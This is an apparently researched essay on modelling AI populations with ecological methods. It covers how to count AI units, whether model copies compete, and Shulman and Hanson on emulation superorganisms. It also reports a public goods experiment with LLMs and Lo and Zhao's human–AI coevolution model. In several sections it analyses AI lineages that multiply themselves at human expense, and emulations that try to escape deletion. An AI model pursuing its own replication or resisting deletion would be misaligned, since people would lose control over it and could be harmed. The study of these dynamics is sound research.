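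Ten would not be a strict limit in practice. A richer company could pay for more models, and a company may keep an unprofitable one for other reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would begin offering continued access to retired models with Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, citing the model's character and its popularity with users. The limit also applies only to active weight sets. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired model becomes dormant and the company can bring it back.

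Both kinds of limit can operate at once. The modeller can then write one equation for the number of weight sets, limited by the cost of serving them, and another for the number of instances, limited by computing power. Competition with people for electricity belongs in the instance equation, because running instances is what uses the electricity.

Pedersen and Tuomi also propose a way to measure how much each level matters for selection. They change each trait at that level by one unit, find how much fitness changes, and add up the squares of the fitness changes. They expect the traits of whole clones to matter little if the shoots have separated, and more if the shoots are still connected and share resources. A modeller could use this measure to compare the traits of deployments, such as budgets, with the traits of weight sets, but the result would again depend on the units. Measuring budgets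 in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would make a one-unit change a thousand times as large, and the square of the resulting fitness change about a million times as large.

### Counting computing work instead

A modeller can avoid choosing among instances, deployments and weight sets by measuring the total work the AI systems do, much as ecologists often measure biomass instead of counting organisms. Shiller lists "cognitive work done", measured in basic computations, as an alternative to counting digital minds.

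It also removes the dependence on speed. If each instance in the invented contest produces 50 tokens a second, the carrying capacity of 30 billion instances becomes 1.5 trillion tokens a second. The ordinary conversion applies with k = 1/50, because one token a second is a fiftieth of an instance. α12 becomes 0.01 people per token a second, and α21 becomes 10 tokens a second per person. AI still wins, since α21 K1 is 100 billion against a K2 of 1.5 trillion, and α12 K2 is still 15 billion against a K1 of 10 billion.

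If new software makes every instance twice as fast without increasing the total output, the values measured in tokens don't have to change. A modeller who counted instances would have to halve K2 to 15 billion, double α12 to 1 and halve α21 to 0.1.

Total work is a safe replacement for a head count only under certain conditions, which De Roos, Metz and Persson (2013), in *Ontogenetic symmetry and asymmetry in energetics*, worked out for animals. They started with a model that tracks individuals of every size as they eat, grow, reproduce and die. They then asked when a modeller could replace it with a single equation for the population's total biomass, B:

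dB/dt = (new biomass per gram − death rate) × B

New biomass includes both growth and offspring. The equation works if the quantity in brackets is the same for individuals of all sizes. Otherwise, the modeller has to know how many individuals there are of each size, as well as B. The population's effect on its food supply must also depend only on B. So a gram of young fish and a gram of old fish have to eat the same amount, produce the same amount of new biomass and run the same risk of death.

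Real animals often break these conditions. In some of the models that De Roos and colleagues studied, a small departure from the conditions was enough that killing more animals increased the total weight of the young or of the adults. Somewhat larger departures produced population cycles caused by the mix of sizes.

For AI, the equivalent conditions would be that a unit of computing work uses the same electricity, brings in the same money for expansion and runs the same risk of shutdown in a small deployment as in a large one. These conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. A busy service can run larger batches, so it usually needs less electricity per token than a service with few users. A large operator may also survive a bad month that would bankrupt a small one. A modeller who suspects these differences matter could use separate equations for large and small services.

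Another weakness of counting tokens is that a token from a model with 70 billion weights takes about ten times as much computation as one from a model with 7 billion. Counting basic operations corrects for this. It also suits a population model of competition for electricity, because electricity use depends closely on the number of operations.

Counting computing operations suits a model of competition for jobs less well. Suppose a company replaces the large model in its bookkeeping agents with the small one, and the agents do the same accounts just as well. The agents now perform a tenth as many operations, but human bookkeepers get no work back. The effect of one operation on human employment is now ten times as large, so α12 has to change. Completed tasks would be a steadier unit, if the modeller could define a task.

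Shiller notes two other difficulties with counting computations. One is that a bare total is hard to interpret, because few readers know whether 10²⁴ operations a second is a lot of AI. A modeller can help by giving the equivalent number of instances of a named model running at a stated speed. The other is that estimates depend heavily on how busy the chips are. Sales figures may show how many chips exist and their full capacity, but if the modeller assumes that the chips do useful work 60 percent of the time and the true figure is 30 percent, the estimate of the AI population will be twice as high as it should be.

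## Whether copies of one model compete with each other

After choosing a counting unit, a modeller still has to decide whether AI units limit one another's growth, as the logistic equation assumes. A million copies of one model can share the same weights, owner and instructions, so calling them competitors sounds odd. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "compete" to mean three different things.

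### Crowding, selection and rivalry

*Crowding* is the slowdown in growth that a shared limit causes in the logistic equation. *Selection within a population* is a change in its make-up that occurs because units with different inherited traits multiply at different rates. *Deliberate rivalry* is behaviour that aims to get something at another unit's expense. Crowding and deliberate rivalry can occur separately, as when seedlings crowd one another without any aim or two chess players compete without using up each other's food.

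Suppose an operator has chips for 1,000 instances, all with the same weights and instructions. Under the logistic equation, growth per instance is 90 percent of its unhindered rate when 100 are running and 10 percent when 900 are running. The copies therefore limit one another's growth, but there is no selection among them, because the covariance that measures selection in Price's equation is zero if every copy has the same trait. Some copies may have more successors than others by chance, but the new copies will be the same as the old ones.

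Whether the copies are also rivals depends on what they aim for. When request number 1,001 arrives, the operator's software queues it, and the running instances do nothing to keep it out. The operator could instead give each instance a budget and let it bid for chips. Copies would then have a reason to outbid each other if each was told to finish its own customer's report first, but not if they were all told to finish one shared report.

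Any of the three can occur without the other two:

| Situation | Crowding | Selection | Deliberate rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copies fill a cluster and work on one shared task | Yes | No | No |
| Two versions of a model spread at different speeds, with chips to spare | No | Yes | No |
| Two identical copies play chess on an idle cluster | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, if version A doubles in a month and version B triples, 100 instances of each become 200 and 300. B's share rises from 50 to 60 percent, although no chips have moved from one version to the other.

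### When a set of copies is a population

Sharing weights doesn't by itself make a set of copies a population in the biological sense. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reviews the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, which describes populations by several measures that come in degrees. One is "competitive interaction with respect to reproduction". It is high when an extra offspring for one individual means fewer for the others, and zero when it doesn't change how many the others have. Godfrey-Smith writes this measure as α, but it is different from the competition coefficient.

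On a full cluster, each extra copy that one customer's agent starts leaves room for one fewer from other customers, so measured competition is high. An extra copy displaces nothing if half the chips are idle. Competition also depends on the timescale. If sites in Dublin and Oregon can't share work, a copy running in one doesn't displace a copy in the other that day, but over several years the company has to divide one chip budget between the two sites.

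Many instances also have no offspring to count, because the operator starts each customer's chat from the stored weights rather than from another chat. Godfrey-Smith's measure makes more sense for things that get copied, such as an agent that launches helpers, a successful set of instructions, or a weight set.

The philosopher Roberta Millstein defines a population as a group of organisms of the same species that actually interact in ways that affect their survival or reproduction. She places its boundary where such interactions become much rarer. Many biologists use the word more loosely, for whatever group suits their study.

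Millstein's definition would exclude some sets of identical AI copies. If 10,000 people each run the same open model on their own laptop, and the copies never exchange messages or draw on a common budget, they hardly count as a population. Instances that bid for the same chips interact a great deal, even if they come from different companies. Whether those instances belong in one population depends on what replaces "same species", which biology can't settle for software. A modeller could use the model family, or group units that need the same resources.

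A logistic equation would probably be a mistake for the 10,000 laptop copies, because a new copy on one laptop doesn't slow the spread of the rest. Their number may still level off once everybody who wants a copy has one. In that case the modeller should set the limit, K, to the number of interested people.

### One equation or ten

Even when copies clearly limit one another, whether this counts as competition within a population depends on the grouping. Suppose one model family has 500,000 running instances and chips for a million. Leaving people out, the equation for the family is:

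dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

N/K is 0.5, so crowding halves the growth rate. Now suppose the modeller divides the instances into ten groups of 50,000, by customer or by data centre, and gives each group its own equation. For group 1:

dN₁/dt = r N₁ (1 − (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₁₀)/K)

All the competition coefficients are 1, because an instance in another group uses as much computing power as one in the same group. Growth is still half its unhindered rate, but group 1's own instances now account for only 0.05 of the 0.5 reduction, and the other nine groups account for 0.45. The modeller has turned nine tenths of the competition within a population into competition between populations without changing anything in the data centres. Adding the ten equations gives the original one.

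The ten equations are easy to misuse, though. With every coefficient at exactly 1, all the groups grow at the same proportional rate and their shares stay constant. In a version that counts whole individuals, the shares would drift by chance. A modeller who estimated the coefficients from noisy data might get 0.99 for every one and predict that the ten groups will coexist indefinitely, or get 1.01 and predict that one group will eliminate the others. Both forecasts would come from measurement error, since the instances are identical.

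Grouping can also change what the modeller calls selection. Suppose half the family's instances run an older version and half run a newer one that spreads faster. A single equation for the family doesn't show the shift between versions, which a biologist would call selection within the family. With one equation per version, the same shift looks like one population displacing another. The evolutionary biologist Mallet argues that natural selection and competition for resources are identical, because both depend entirely on differences in growth per head. On that usage, identical copies with the same growth rate don't compete, however full the cluster is. The usage is consistent, but a modeller who adopts it still needs the crowding term.

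### A family counted as one unit

If the whole family counts as one unit, there is no second unit inside it to compete with. Its growth is still limited because its copies need chips, and that limit moves into the equation for k, the number of instances inside the unit. Similarly, a pig stops growing even though it has no rivals inside its body. Counting the family as one unit therefore doesn't show that it has an advantage over eight billion people who compete with each other.

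Leaving out the limit can reverse a forecast. In one of the invented cases near the start, K1 was 1,000 people, K2 was 2,000 AI units, α12 was 0.25 and α21 was 1. Both populations persisted. Suppose a modeller reasons that copies of one model don't compete, and deletes N2 from the crowding term in its own equation:

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − α21 N1/K2)

The number of people never exceeds 1,000, so the bracket never falls below 0.5 and the AI population grows forever. Once the AI population passes 4,000 units, the human population shrinks whatever its size, and eventually dies out. The forecast has changed from coexistence to extinction because the modeller assumed that copies that aren't rivals don't crowd each other.

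Ending rivalry can still change the numbers. Argentine ants that stopped fighting each other raised more young on the same food. Similarly, AI agents could do more work on the same chips if they spent less computing power on outbidding or guarding against each other. That would justify raising K2, but not removing it.

### What copies could inherit

Copies of one weight set start with identical weights, but they can differ in other ways that affect how fast they multiply and that pass to new copies.

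The simplest case is competition between copies with different instructions. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sales agents on one weight set, half with prompt A and half with prompt B. Customers prefer prompt A, so the number of A agents grows by 10 percent a month while the number of B agents falls by 10 percent. After six months there are about 886 A agents and 266 B agents, and A's share has risen from 50 to 77 percent. This is selection among deployments, and a modeller who looked only at weights would miss it because all the agents have the same weights.

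An agent's memory matters for selection among copies of a model only if someone copies it into new agents. For example, an agent may write itself a note to take short jobs and turn down long ones, and it may earn more money by following the note. If the operator sets up the next agent from a copy of that agent's files, the note spreads. If every new agent starts with an empty memory, the note is lost when the agent closes, just as a mutation in a pig's skin is lost when the pig dies.

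Language models also generate text partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers, and one answer may be much better. The better answer becomes a heritable trait only if someone saves it, for example as a sample answer in the instructions for future copies.

Later training produces the most durable differences, because every instance of the new version starts with the changed weights. But under an exact-match count, the old and new versions are different weight sets, so selection between them takes place within a model family, not among copies of one model.

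To prevent selection among copies, an operator can therefore start each one from the same files and discard whatever it has learned. This also discards any useful lessons, and researchers disagree about whether preventing selection justifies that loss.

### The case that copies act as one

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies of a whole brain emulation would often be better off acting together. Such an emulation is a hypothetical program that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

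People work better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. But this practice would involve deleting enormous numbers of copies, and an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

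Training offers a larger gain, because an employer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The employer could also keep the copies' aims alike by thoroughly testing a saved state for loyalty, then deleting each copy made from it before experience changed that copy's values.

Shulman notes that in a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. A human mind with the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided that a recent copy carried on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. An original who makes two copies and cares equally about both will also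 want them to care about each other.

Shulman argues that cheap copying would push emulations' wages down until they barely covered the rent on their hardware. A lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the rest for computing power, and emulations unwilling to be deleted could no longer afford to run. He therefore expects a great deal of rivalry between lineages but little within them.

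Shulman's superorganism has no internal rivalry, but it still faces the other two kinds of competition, selection and crowding. Its training scheme selects severely among copies, since the ones that learn best become the template and the rest leave no successors. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could respond to crowding by limiting the number of copies it makes to keep its profits up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of N copies with a rare skill earns 10 − N/100 dollars an hour and needs hardware costing $2 an hour. If each copy makes another whenever the new one would earn enough to cover its hardware, N rises to 800, where each earns $2. A lineage that acted as one to maximize its total profit would stop at 400, where each copy earns $6 and the lineage makes a profit of $1,600 an hour. The population would be half as large, even with the same chips available. This works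 only if no other lineage can do the same job, since a rival would add the missing copies.

Shared aims would also change how much a loss of copies matters. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its enemy but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism might see it as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because new hardware would soon restore its numbers. Counting emulations would show a 90 percent loss for that power, while counting lineages would show only the loss of the enemy.

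Operators of language models already have some of what Shulman describes. Each new chat starts from the same weights, and the instance stops when the work is done, without anyone having to persuade it. The assumption that copies share aims fits language models less well than copies of a person, who would start with that person's loyalties, because a language model gets many of its aims from whoever writes its instructions.

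### The case that copies diverge

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are the most efficient way to get them.

One objection is that copies doing different jobs will adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. If a lineage keeps returning to a single saved state, one copy has to serve for every job, and the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Developers of language models can sometimes avoid choosing a single copy by merging weights, but the merged model may also be worse than a specialist at the specialist's task.

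Hanson also doubts that anyone can store a mind's values like a small file and keep them the same while the rest of the mind changes. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Biology and business both suggest a limit to how closely the parts of a large system can share values, since the parts of one brain share them more closely than the members of a species do, and a team shares them more closely than a nation. Even minds with identical values can coordinate poorly, just as two people who want the same thing can get in each other's way.

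Hanson proposes property, contracts and trade instead. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived under similar conditions, facing starvation if they couldn't grow enough food on their land. Emulations would already need property rights to stop copies of other emulations from stealing from them, and extending those rights to copies of the same emulation would add little cost.

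At small scales, the two positions are closer than they look. Hanson accepts that all the workers in some line of work may be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that they will find it somewhat easier to coordinate. The dispute is about whether this extends to whole economies, which depends on how hard it is to keep many copies' aims the same while they do different work. Neither author measures that difficulty. Hanson's comparison with organisms and firms is useful evidence that it increases with scale, but organisms and firms, unlike groups of copies, cannot regularly restore their members from saved files.

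For today's AI systems, separate owners are a more immediate reason for copies to work against each other. Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a case use the same model. Each firm's instances search for weaknesses in the other firm's arguments, so instances with identical weights have opposed aims. *This Is So Claude!* asks whether separate memories and plans, strategic interaction and different behaviour make simultaneous runs different agents. By any of those tests, the two firms' instances look like different agents, even if a reader would recognise both sets of briefs as the work of the same model.

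Their rivalry may even increase the model's numbers. If each firm responds to the other by adding 100 research instances, N2 rises by 200, and the developer sells more computing time than it would have if the firms had settled. So a modeller can't assume that deliberate rivalry among copies slows population growth as crowding does, because it can speed growth up until the chips run out.

### Copies in a public goods game

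Experiments can partly answer whether copies treat one another as rivals. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game, which economists use to measure cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players.

With two players, each point in the pot returns only 0.8 points to the player who gave it. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both give everything and 10 if both keep everything. If one gives everything and the other nothing, the giver ends with 8 and the free-rider with 18. A player who cares only about its own score therefore does best by giving nothing, whatever the other does.

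Playing against a copy might change that reasoning. If two copies are sure to make the same choice, they either both give and get 16 points each or both keep and get 10, so giving is better. Giving can also be better when the copies don't always agree. Suppose each copy gives everything or nothing, and the two choices agree with probability p. Giving then earns an average of 16p + 8(1 − p) points, and keeping earns 10p + 18(1 − p), so giving is better if p is above 0.625. The copies don't need a shared goal or any communication, only a belief that the other will reason in the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to give, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

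Long and Teplica tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. In the first two of their three studies, GPT-4o played Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 played Qwen3. They told each player to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own score, or simply to follow the rules. They also told players in half the games that the opponent was another AI agent, and in the other half that it was the player's own model, so GPT-4o, for example, read that it was playing GPT-4o. This was false, so these studies test the effect of believing that the opponent is a copy. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

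The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when the instructions named the opponent as itself.

| Model | Both collective, study 1 | Both collective, study 2 | Both selfish, study 1 | Both selfish, study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

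In the first study, players with selfish instructions gave more to a supposed copy, which fits the argument about matching choices, but players with collective instructions gave less, which does not fit it. Long and Teplica suggest that the models were wary of an opponent as capable as themselves, but this is a guess, because the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned playing against themselves.

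The second study used reworded instructions, no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and didn't ask for reasoning. Long and Teplica had noticed that Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition, once counting a seventh reminder. In the table, most of the changes shrank to about half a point or less, and for Llama 4 and Qwen3 the increase among selfish players became a decrease. Long and Teplica conclude that the effect survived in a slightly weaker form, but much of the original effect may have come from the reminders or the wording.

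Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, for 50 games under each condition. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told that the other players were also Sonnet 4. When told the same about its own copies, Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more with collective instructions but less with selfish ones, and Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more with selfish instructions. Across all the models, 7 of 12 comparisons were statistically significant, but none of GPT-4o's were.

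The same collective instructions went with lower contributions to a supposed copy in the first study, but with higher ones in this study for three of the four models. It isn't clear why the results differed, because the studies also used different wording and numbers of players.

Even the third study doesn't show whether copies cooperate more than instances of different models do. The players were copies in both conditions, and only the description changed. To test the effect of being a copy, a study would have to compare four instances of one model with a mixed group and give both groups the same description. The players also couldn't talk to each other or use their points for anything. An experiment closer to a population model would let players use their points to run more copies.

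In ordinary use, a copy may not recognise another copy. Argentine ants recognise colony members by scent, but an AI agent that receives a message may have only the text to identify the sender. Long and Teplica cite mixed evidence on whether models can recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could tell their own writing from that of other models and people. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues had models write security questions and then try to pick out their own answers. They found no consistent ability to do so. The models seemed to choose the best answer, regardless of who had written it.

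Researchers have also studied which identities models will accept, including descriptions in which the AI is something larger than one conversation. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, which extends experiments from *The Artificial Self*, gave models self-contradictory identities in their instructions and offered them a switch to coherent ones. Some models stably preferred to keep the contradictory identity, and a weaker form of the pattern appeared even in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model that describes itself and all its copies as one being may therefore only be repeating its instructions. *This Is So Claude!* points out that a model's willingness to adopt a boundary doesn't establish that the boundary is real. That willingness also doesn't show how the model would treat a copy that wanted the same chips.

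<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the results of the identity experiments in "The Artificial Self". The paper was refused for use, and the researcher's question whether the refusal also covers the authors' separate post (S5) was still open, so S5 is not used. -->

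## Shared failures and a human–AI model counted in different ways

A faulty update to the weights, a power cut or a developer's bankruptcy can stop all copies of a model at once, however many there are and whether or not they compete. Large numbers protect a population from bad luck only if its members fail independently.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose the copies of a model triple in a good generation and shrink to a tenth in a bad one, which has a 10 percent chance. If each copy has its own luck, a million copies will divide in every generation into about 900,000 that triple and 100,000 that shrink to 10,000. The new total is 2,710,000, so the population grows by a factor of 2.71 nearly every time:

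0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.71

If bad luck strikes all the copies together, the whole population usually triples but occasionally loses 90 percent of its members. Ten generations with one bad one among them multiply it by 3⁹ × 0.1, or 1,968. Ten generations at 2.71 would multiply it by about 21,400. The long-run growth per generation under shared failures is the tenth root of 1,968:

3^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 2.14

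This is the geometric mean of the growth factors. In *On geometric mean fitness*, Autzen and Okasha (2022) trace its use as a measure of fitness to attempts to understand natural selection in changing environments.

The ordinary average is misleading when failures are shared. Average growth across many such populations is still 2.71 per generation, but after ten generations, the 35 percent of populations that have had no bad generation contribute 96 percent of the average size.

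*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) simulates a more extreme case, in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75 percent chance of sun. In the sun, every valley nest produces three offspring and every plateau nest none, and in the rain it is the other way round. Ten animals that always chose the valley had 15,943,230 descendants after 13 generations, but none after it rained in the next generation. Animals that chose the valley 75 percent of the time had only 31,149 descendants at generation 13, but nearly 174 million at generation 25. If each animal had its own weather, always choosing the valley would have been the better strategy.

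Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out the cost of mixing in the wrong proportions. If p is the chance of sun and f is the share of animals in the valley, the loss in logarithmic growth per generation is:

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With half the nests in each place, the loss is 0.13, so the population grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.71. As f approaches 1, the loss increases without limit.

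Spreading copies across several model families gives some of the same protection if the families fail independently. The table applies the first example to families that each have a 10 percent chance of a bad generation.

| How failures strike | Long-run growth per generation |
| --- | --- |
| One family, all copies together | 2.14 |
| Two families, separately | 2.57 |
| Three families, separately | 2.65 |
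| Ten families, separately | 2.69 |
| Every copy separately | 2.71 |

Three families recover most of the lost growth. These figures assume that operators redistribute the copies evenly among the families after each generation. If they don't, each family grows at a long-run rate of 2.14, and eventually so does the total. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (2011) describes a similar benefit for animals that move among several patches of habitat. Moving reduces the variation in their growth, which raises their long-run growth rate.

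### Three families or three million instances

Chance events that affect individuals independently average out in a large population. If 3 million instances each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing, 300,000 will fail, give or take roughly 500. Ecologists call this variation demographic stochasticity, and they call chance variation that affects the whole population environmental stochasticity. As *Dominance to egalitarian transition in diverse communities* (2024) explains, demographic fluctuations grow with the square root of the population size, while environmental ones grow in proportion to it.

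With three families instead of 3 million instances, separate luck matters a great deal. If each family has a 10 percent chance of failing, there is a 27 percent chance of losing at least one in a generation, and one chance in a thousand of losing all three. *Can Life History Predict the Effect of Demographic Stochasticity on Extinction Risk?* (2013) quotes a general model, published by Lande in 1998, that combines both kinds of luck. Its usual approximate form is:

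long-run growth rate ≈ r − σe²/2 − σd²/(2N)

Here r is the average growth rate, σe² is the variance due to shared luck, and σd² is the variance due to each unit's own luck. Suppose r is 0.2, σd² is 1 and there is no shared luck. If N is 3 million, the growth rate stays at 0.2. If N is 3, it falls to about 0.03, although the approximation is rough when N is this small.

A modeller can't use the same variances for a count of instances and a count of families, because the unit determines which failures are shared. With three families of a million instances each, a developer's bankruptcy that ended its family would be an independent loss of one unit in the count of families, but a shared failure that removed a million units at once in the count of instances. A model that treated all 3 million instances as independent would therefore miss the main danger. Counting families instead would capture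 the bankruptcy, but not a power cut that stopped every instance and left the weights safely on disk.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that could contain only whole individuals. In one case, individuals averaged 0.76 offspring in bad generations and 1.16 in good ones, and each generation had a 33 percent chance of being bad. The long-run growth factor was just above 1, but only about 75 percent of populations that began with 100 individuals survived for 100 generations. If each individual's line had its own history of good and bad generations, the same figures would give a survival chance above 99 percent.

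Okabe and colleagues also found that populations with the same long-run growth rate can have different chances of survival. When they held the geometric mean at 0.95, so that every population would eventually die out, the ones whose growth varied more were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. A long-run rate therefore can't replace an estimate of extinction risk over a stated period.

A large population has little protection from extinction if bad conditions persist. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) notes that when shared conditions change slowly enough, the risk of extinction no longer depends on the carrying capacity. If a long power shortage shut down every chip, a population with chips for a billion instances would be no safer than one with chips for a million.

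### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, include shared failure in a model of human and AI populations. They define an AI instance as the computing power needed to run one copy of a chosen reference model. A copy of a much larger model counts as several instances, so the AI population, N_A, measures computing power. They group instances into lineages, each with an inherited pattern of behaviour. A lineage could be a model family.

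An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. In each cycle, an instance either provides a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action, or puts all its resources into making more instances. The inherited trait, f, is the probability that an instance takes the aligned action.

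In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m successors and an aligned one has m(1 − c), where c is the cost of helping. A shock occurs with probability p. Afterwards, each instance has h_A successors through the lineage's own ability to recover, and h_H more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Leaving out an optional reward that people can pay in normal generations, the lineage's growth factors are:

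after a shock: g₁ = h_A + h_H [s f + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

in a normal generation: g₂ = m(1 − c f)

long-run growth rate = p ln g₁ + (1 − p) ln g₂

Lo and Zhao justify the shocks by noting that instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure. They also note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. But in their equations, a shock hits every instance of every lineage in the same generation, so spreading instances over several families, which helped in the example above, would give no protection.

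The human equation is:

ln(next N_H / N_H) = γ + Λ(N_A/N_H) [β₊ f − β₋(1 − f)]

N_H is the number of people, and γ is their growth rate without AI. β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. Λ, which Lo and Zhao call exposure, is zero when there is no AI and rises with the number of instances per person.

### Why shared failure can favour helping people

In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, p is 0.05, c is 0.1, m is 2 and h_H is 1. People restore only aligned instances, and AI cannot recover by itself. A lineage that never helps people doubles in every normal generation and disappears at the first shock. A lineage that always helps has a long-run growth factor of 1.75, and one that helps half the time has 1.78, the highest of any mixture. Helping people works like insurance because it slows growth slightly in normal generations but leaves the lineage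 with some instances after a shock.

Helping people is useful insurance for a lineage only because its instances share failures. If the same shocks struck instances independently, as in Brennan and Lo's case of separate weather, a lineage that never helped would grow by a factor of 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, while one that helped half the time would grow by a factor of 1.83. Selection would then favour lineages that never helped.

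Without the optional reward, the share of aligned actions that gives the fastest growth is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, f* is set to 0, and if it is above 1, f* is set to 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The other terms reduce that value when people restore self-directed instances by mistake and when AI can recover without people. If people restore instances without regard to behaviour, s is 0.5 and selection favours zero alignment. AI lineages may still depend on people in that case, but helping people gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. Full alignment is the best strategy when a reward goes reliably to aligned instances and makes up for what they lose by helping.

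People may not keep up the targeting. Lo and Zhao assume that judging AI behaviour takes effort and that people who make no effort still benefit. If both groups benefit equally, selection among humans removes those who make the effort, and alignment then disappears.

Some alignment may also be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao calculate a required share above which human growth stays positive however numerous AI becomes. If f* stays below that share and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines towards zero. But if AI cannot recover from shocks by itself and human help shrinks with the human population, a human decline weakens AI too, and AI can't drive the human population to zero.

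The timing of shocks can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could restore AI more effectively, which made alignment more worthwhile. Two of these simulations began identically, but in one, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back long enough for alignment to pass the required share, and the human population kept growing. In the other, which had only one shock, AI grew faster and the human population declined. In 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, alignment passed the required share within ten human generations.

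These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured the main parameters. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 sets of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, with no reward and with AI unable to recover alone. Alignment exceeded the required share in only 2.4 percent of the sets, and widening or shifting the ranges changed that figure a lot.

### When the lineage decides instead of the instance

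The insurance works because some instances help people while others multiply. Lo and Zhao assume that each instance chooses independently, but note that whether this is true depends on what counts as an individual. In an appendix, they consider the opposite extreme, in which all of a lineage's instances take the same action in each generation. A new set of weights or central instructions could have roughly this effect.

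A lineage whose members all act the same way in each generation can't hedge by having some help and others not. Its long-run growth rate is the average of the rates for always helping and never helping, weighted by how often it does each. Its best strategy is therefore to always help or never help, whichever has the higher rate. The table compares the best share of aligned actions in both versions, with p at 0.05, c at 0.1 and perfect targeting. The shares come from putting these parameters into Lo and Zhao's formulas.

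| AI's own recovery compared with human help (h_A/h_H) | Instances choose separately | Lineage chooses as one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Coordinated lineages stop being aligned once their own recovery exceeds about 16 percent of human help, while independent instances keep some alignment until their recovery reaches 53 percent. Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain. But when a lineage depends heavily on people, coordination doubles the aligned share in this example. Coordination makes both the safest case and the most dangerous one more likely than a mixture.

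### Recounting the model by weight sets

Lo and Zhao do not count the AIs in their model by weight set, so the results of doing so here are an analysis of their equations, not their findings. The formula for f* contains no population numbers, so recounting doesn't change f* if h_A and h_H keep their values, but the results that depend on N_A need more care.

Suppose there are 8 billion people and 16 billion instances, divided equally among 16 weight sets. There are two instances per person, but only one weight set per 500 million people. Let exposure be x/(1 + x), where x is the number of AI units per person, and let γ be 0.05, β₊ be 0.1, β₋ be 0.2 and f be 0.2. If the modeller counts instances, exposure is 0.67 and the human population shrinks by about 4 percent per generation. If the modeller counts weight sets but keeps the same exposure function, exposure is almost zero and the human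 population grows by about 5 percent per generation.

If AI grows mainly through more copies of existing models, the count of weight sets stays at 16 and AI seems unable to outgrow people. A modeller using that count would wrongly conclude that Lo and Zhao's condition for human decline did not hold. The usual conversion fixes this by multiplying the number of weight sets by the number of instances of each.

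The effect of a shock also depends on which unit is counted. A power cut that stops 90 percent of instances may remove no weight sets, and even a cut that stops every instance only makes the weight sets dormant.

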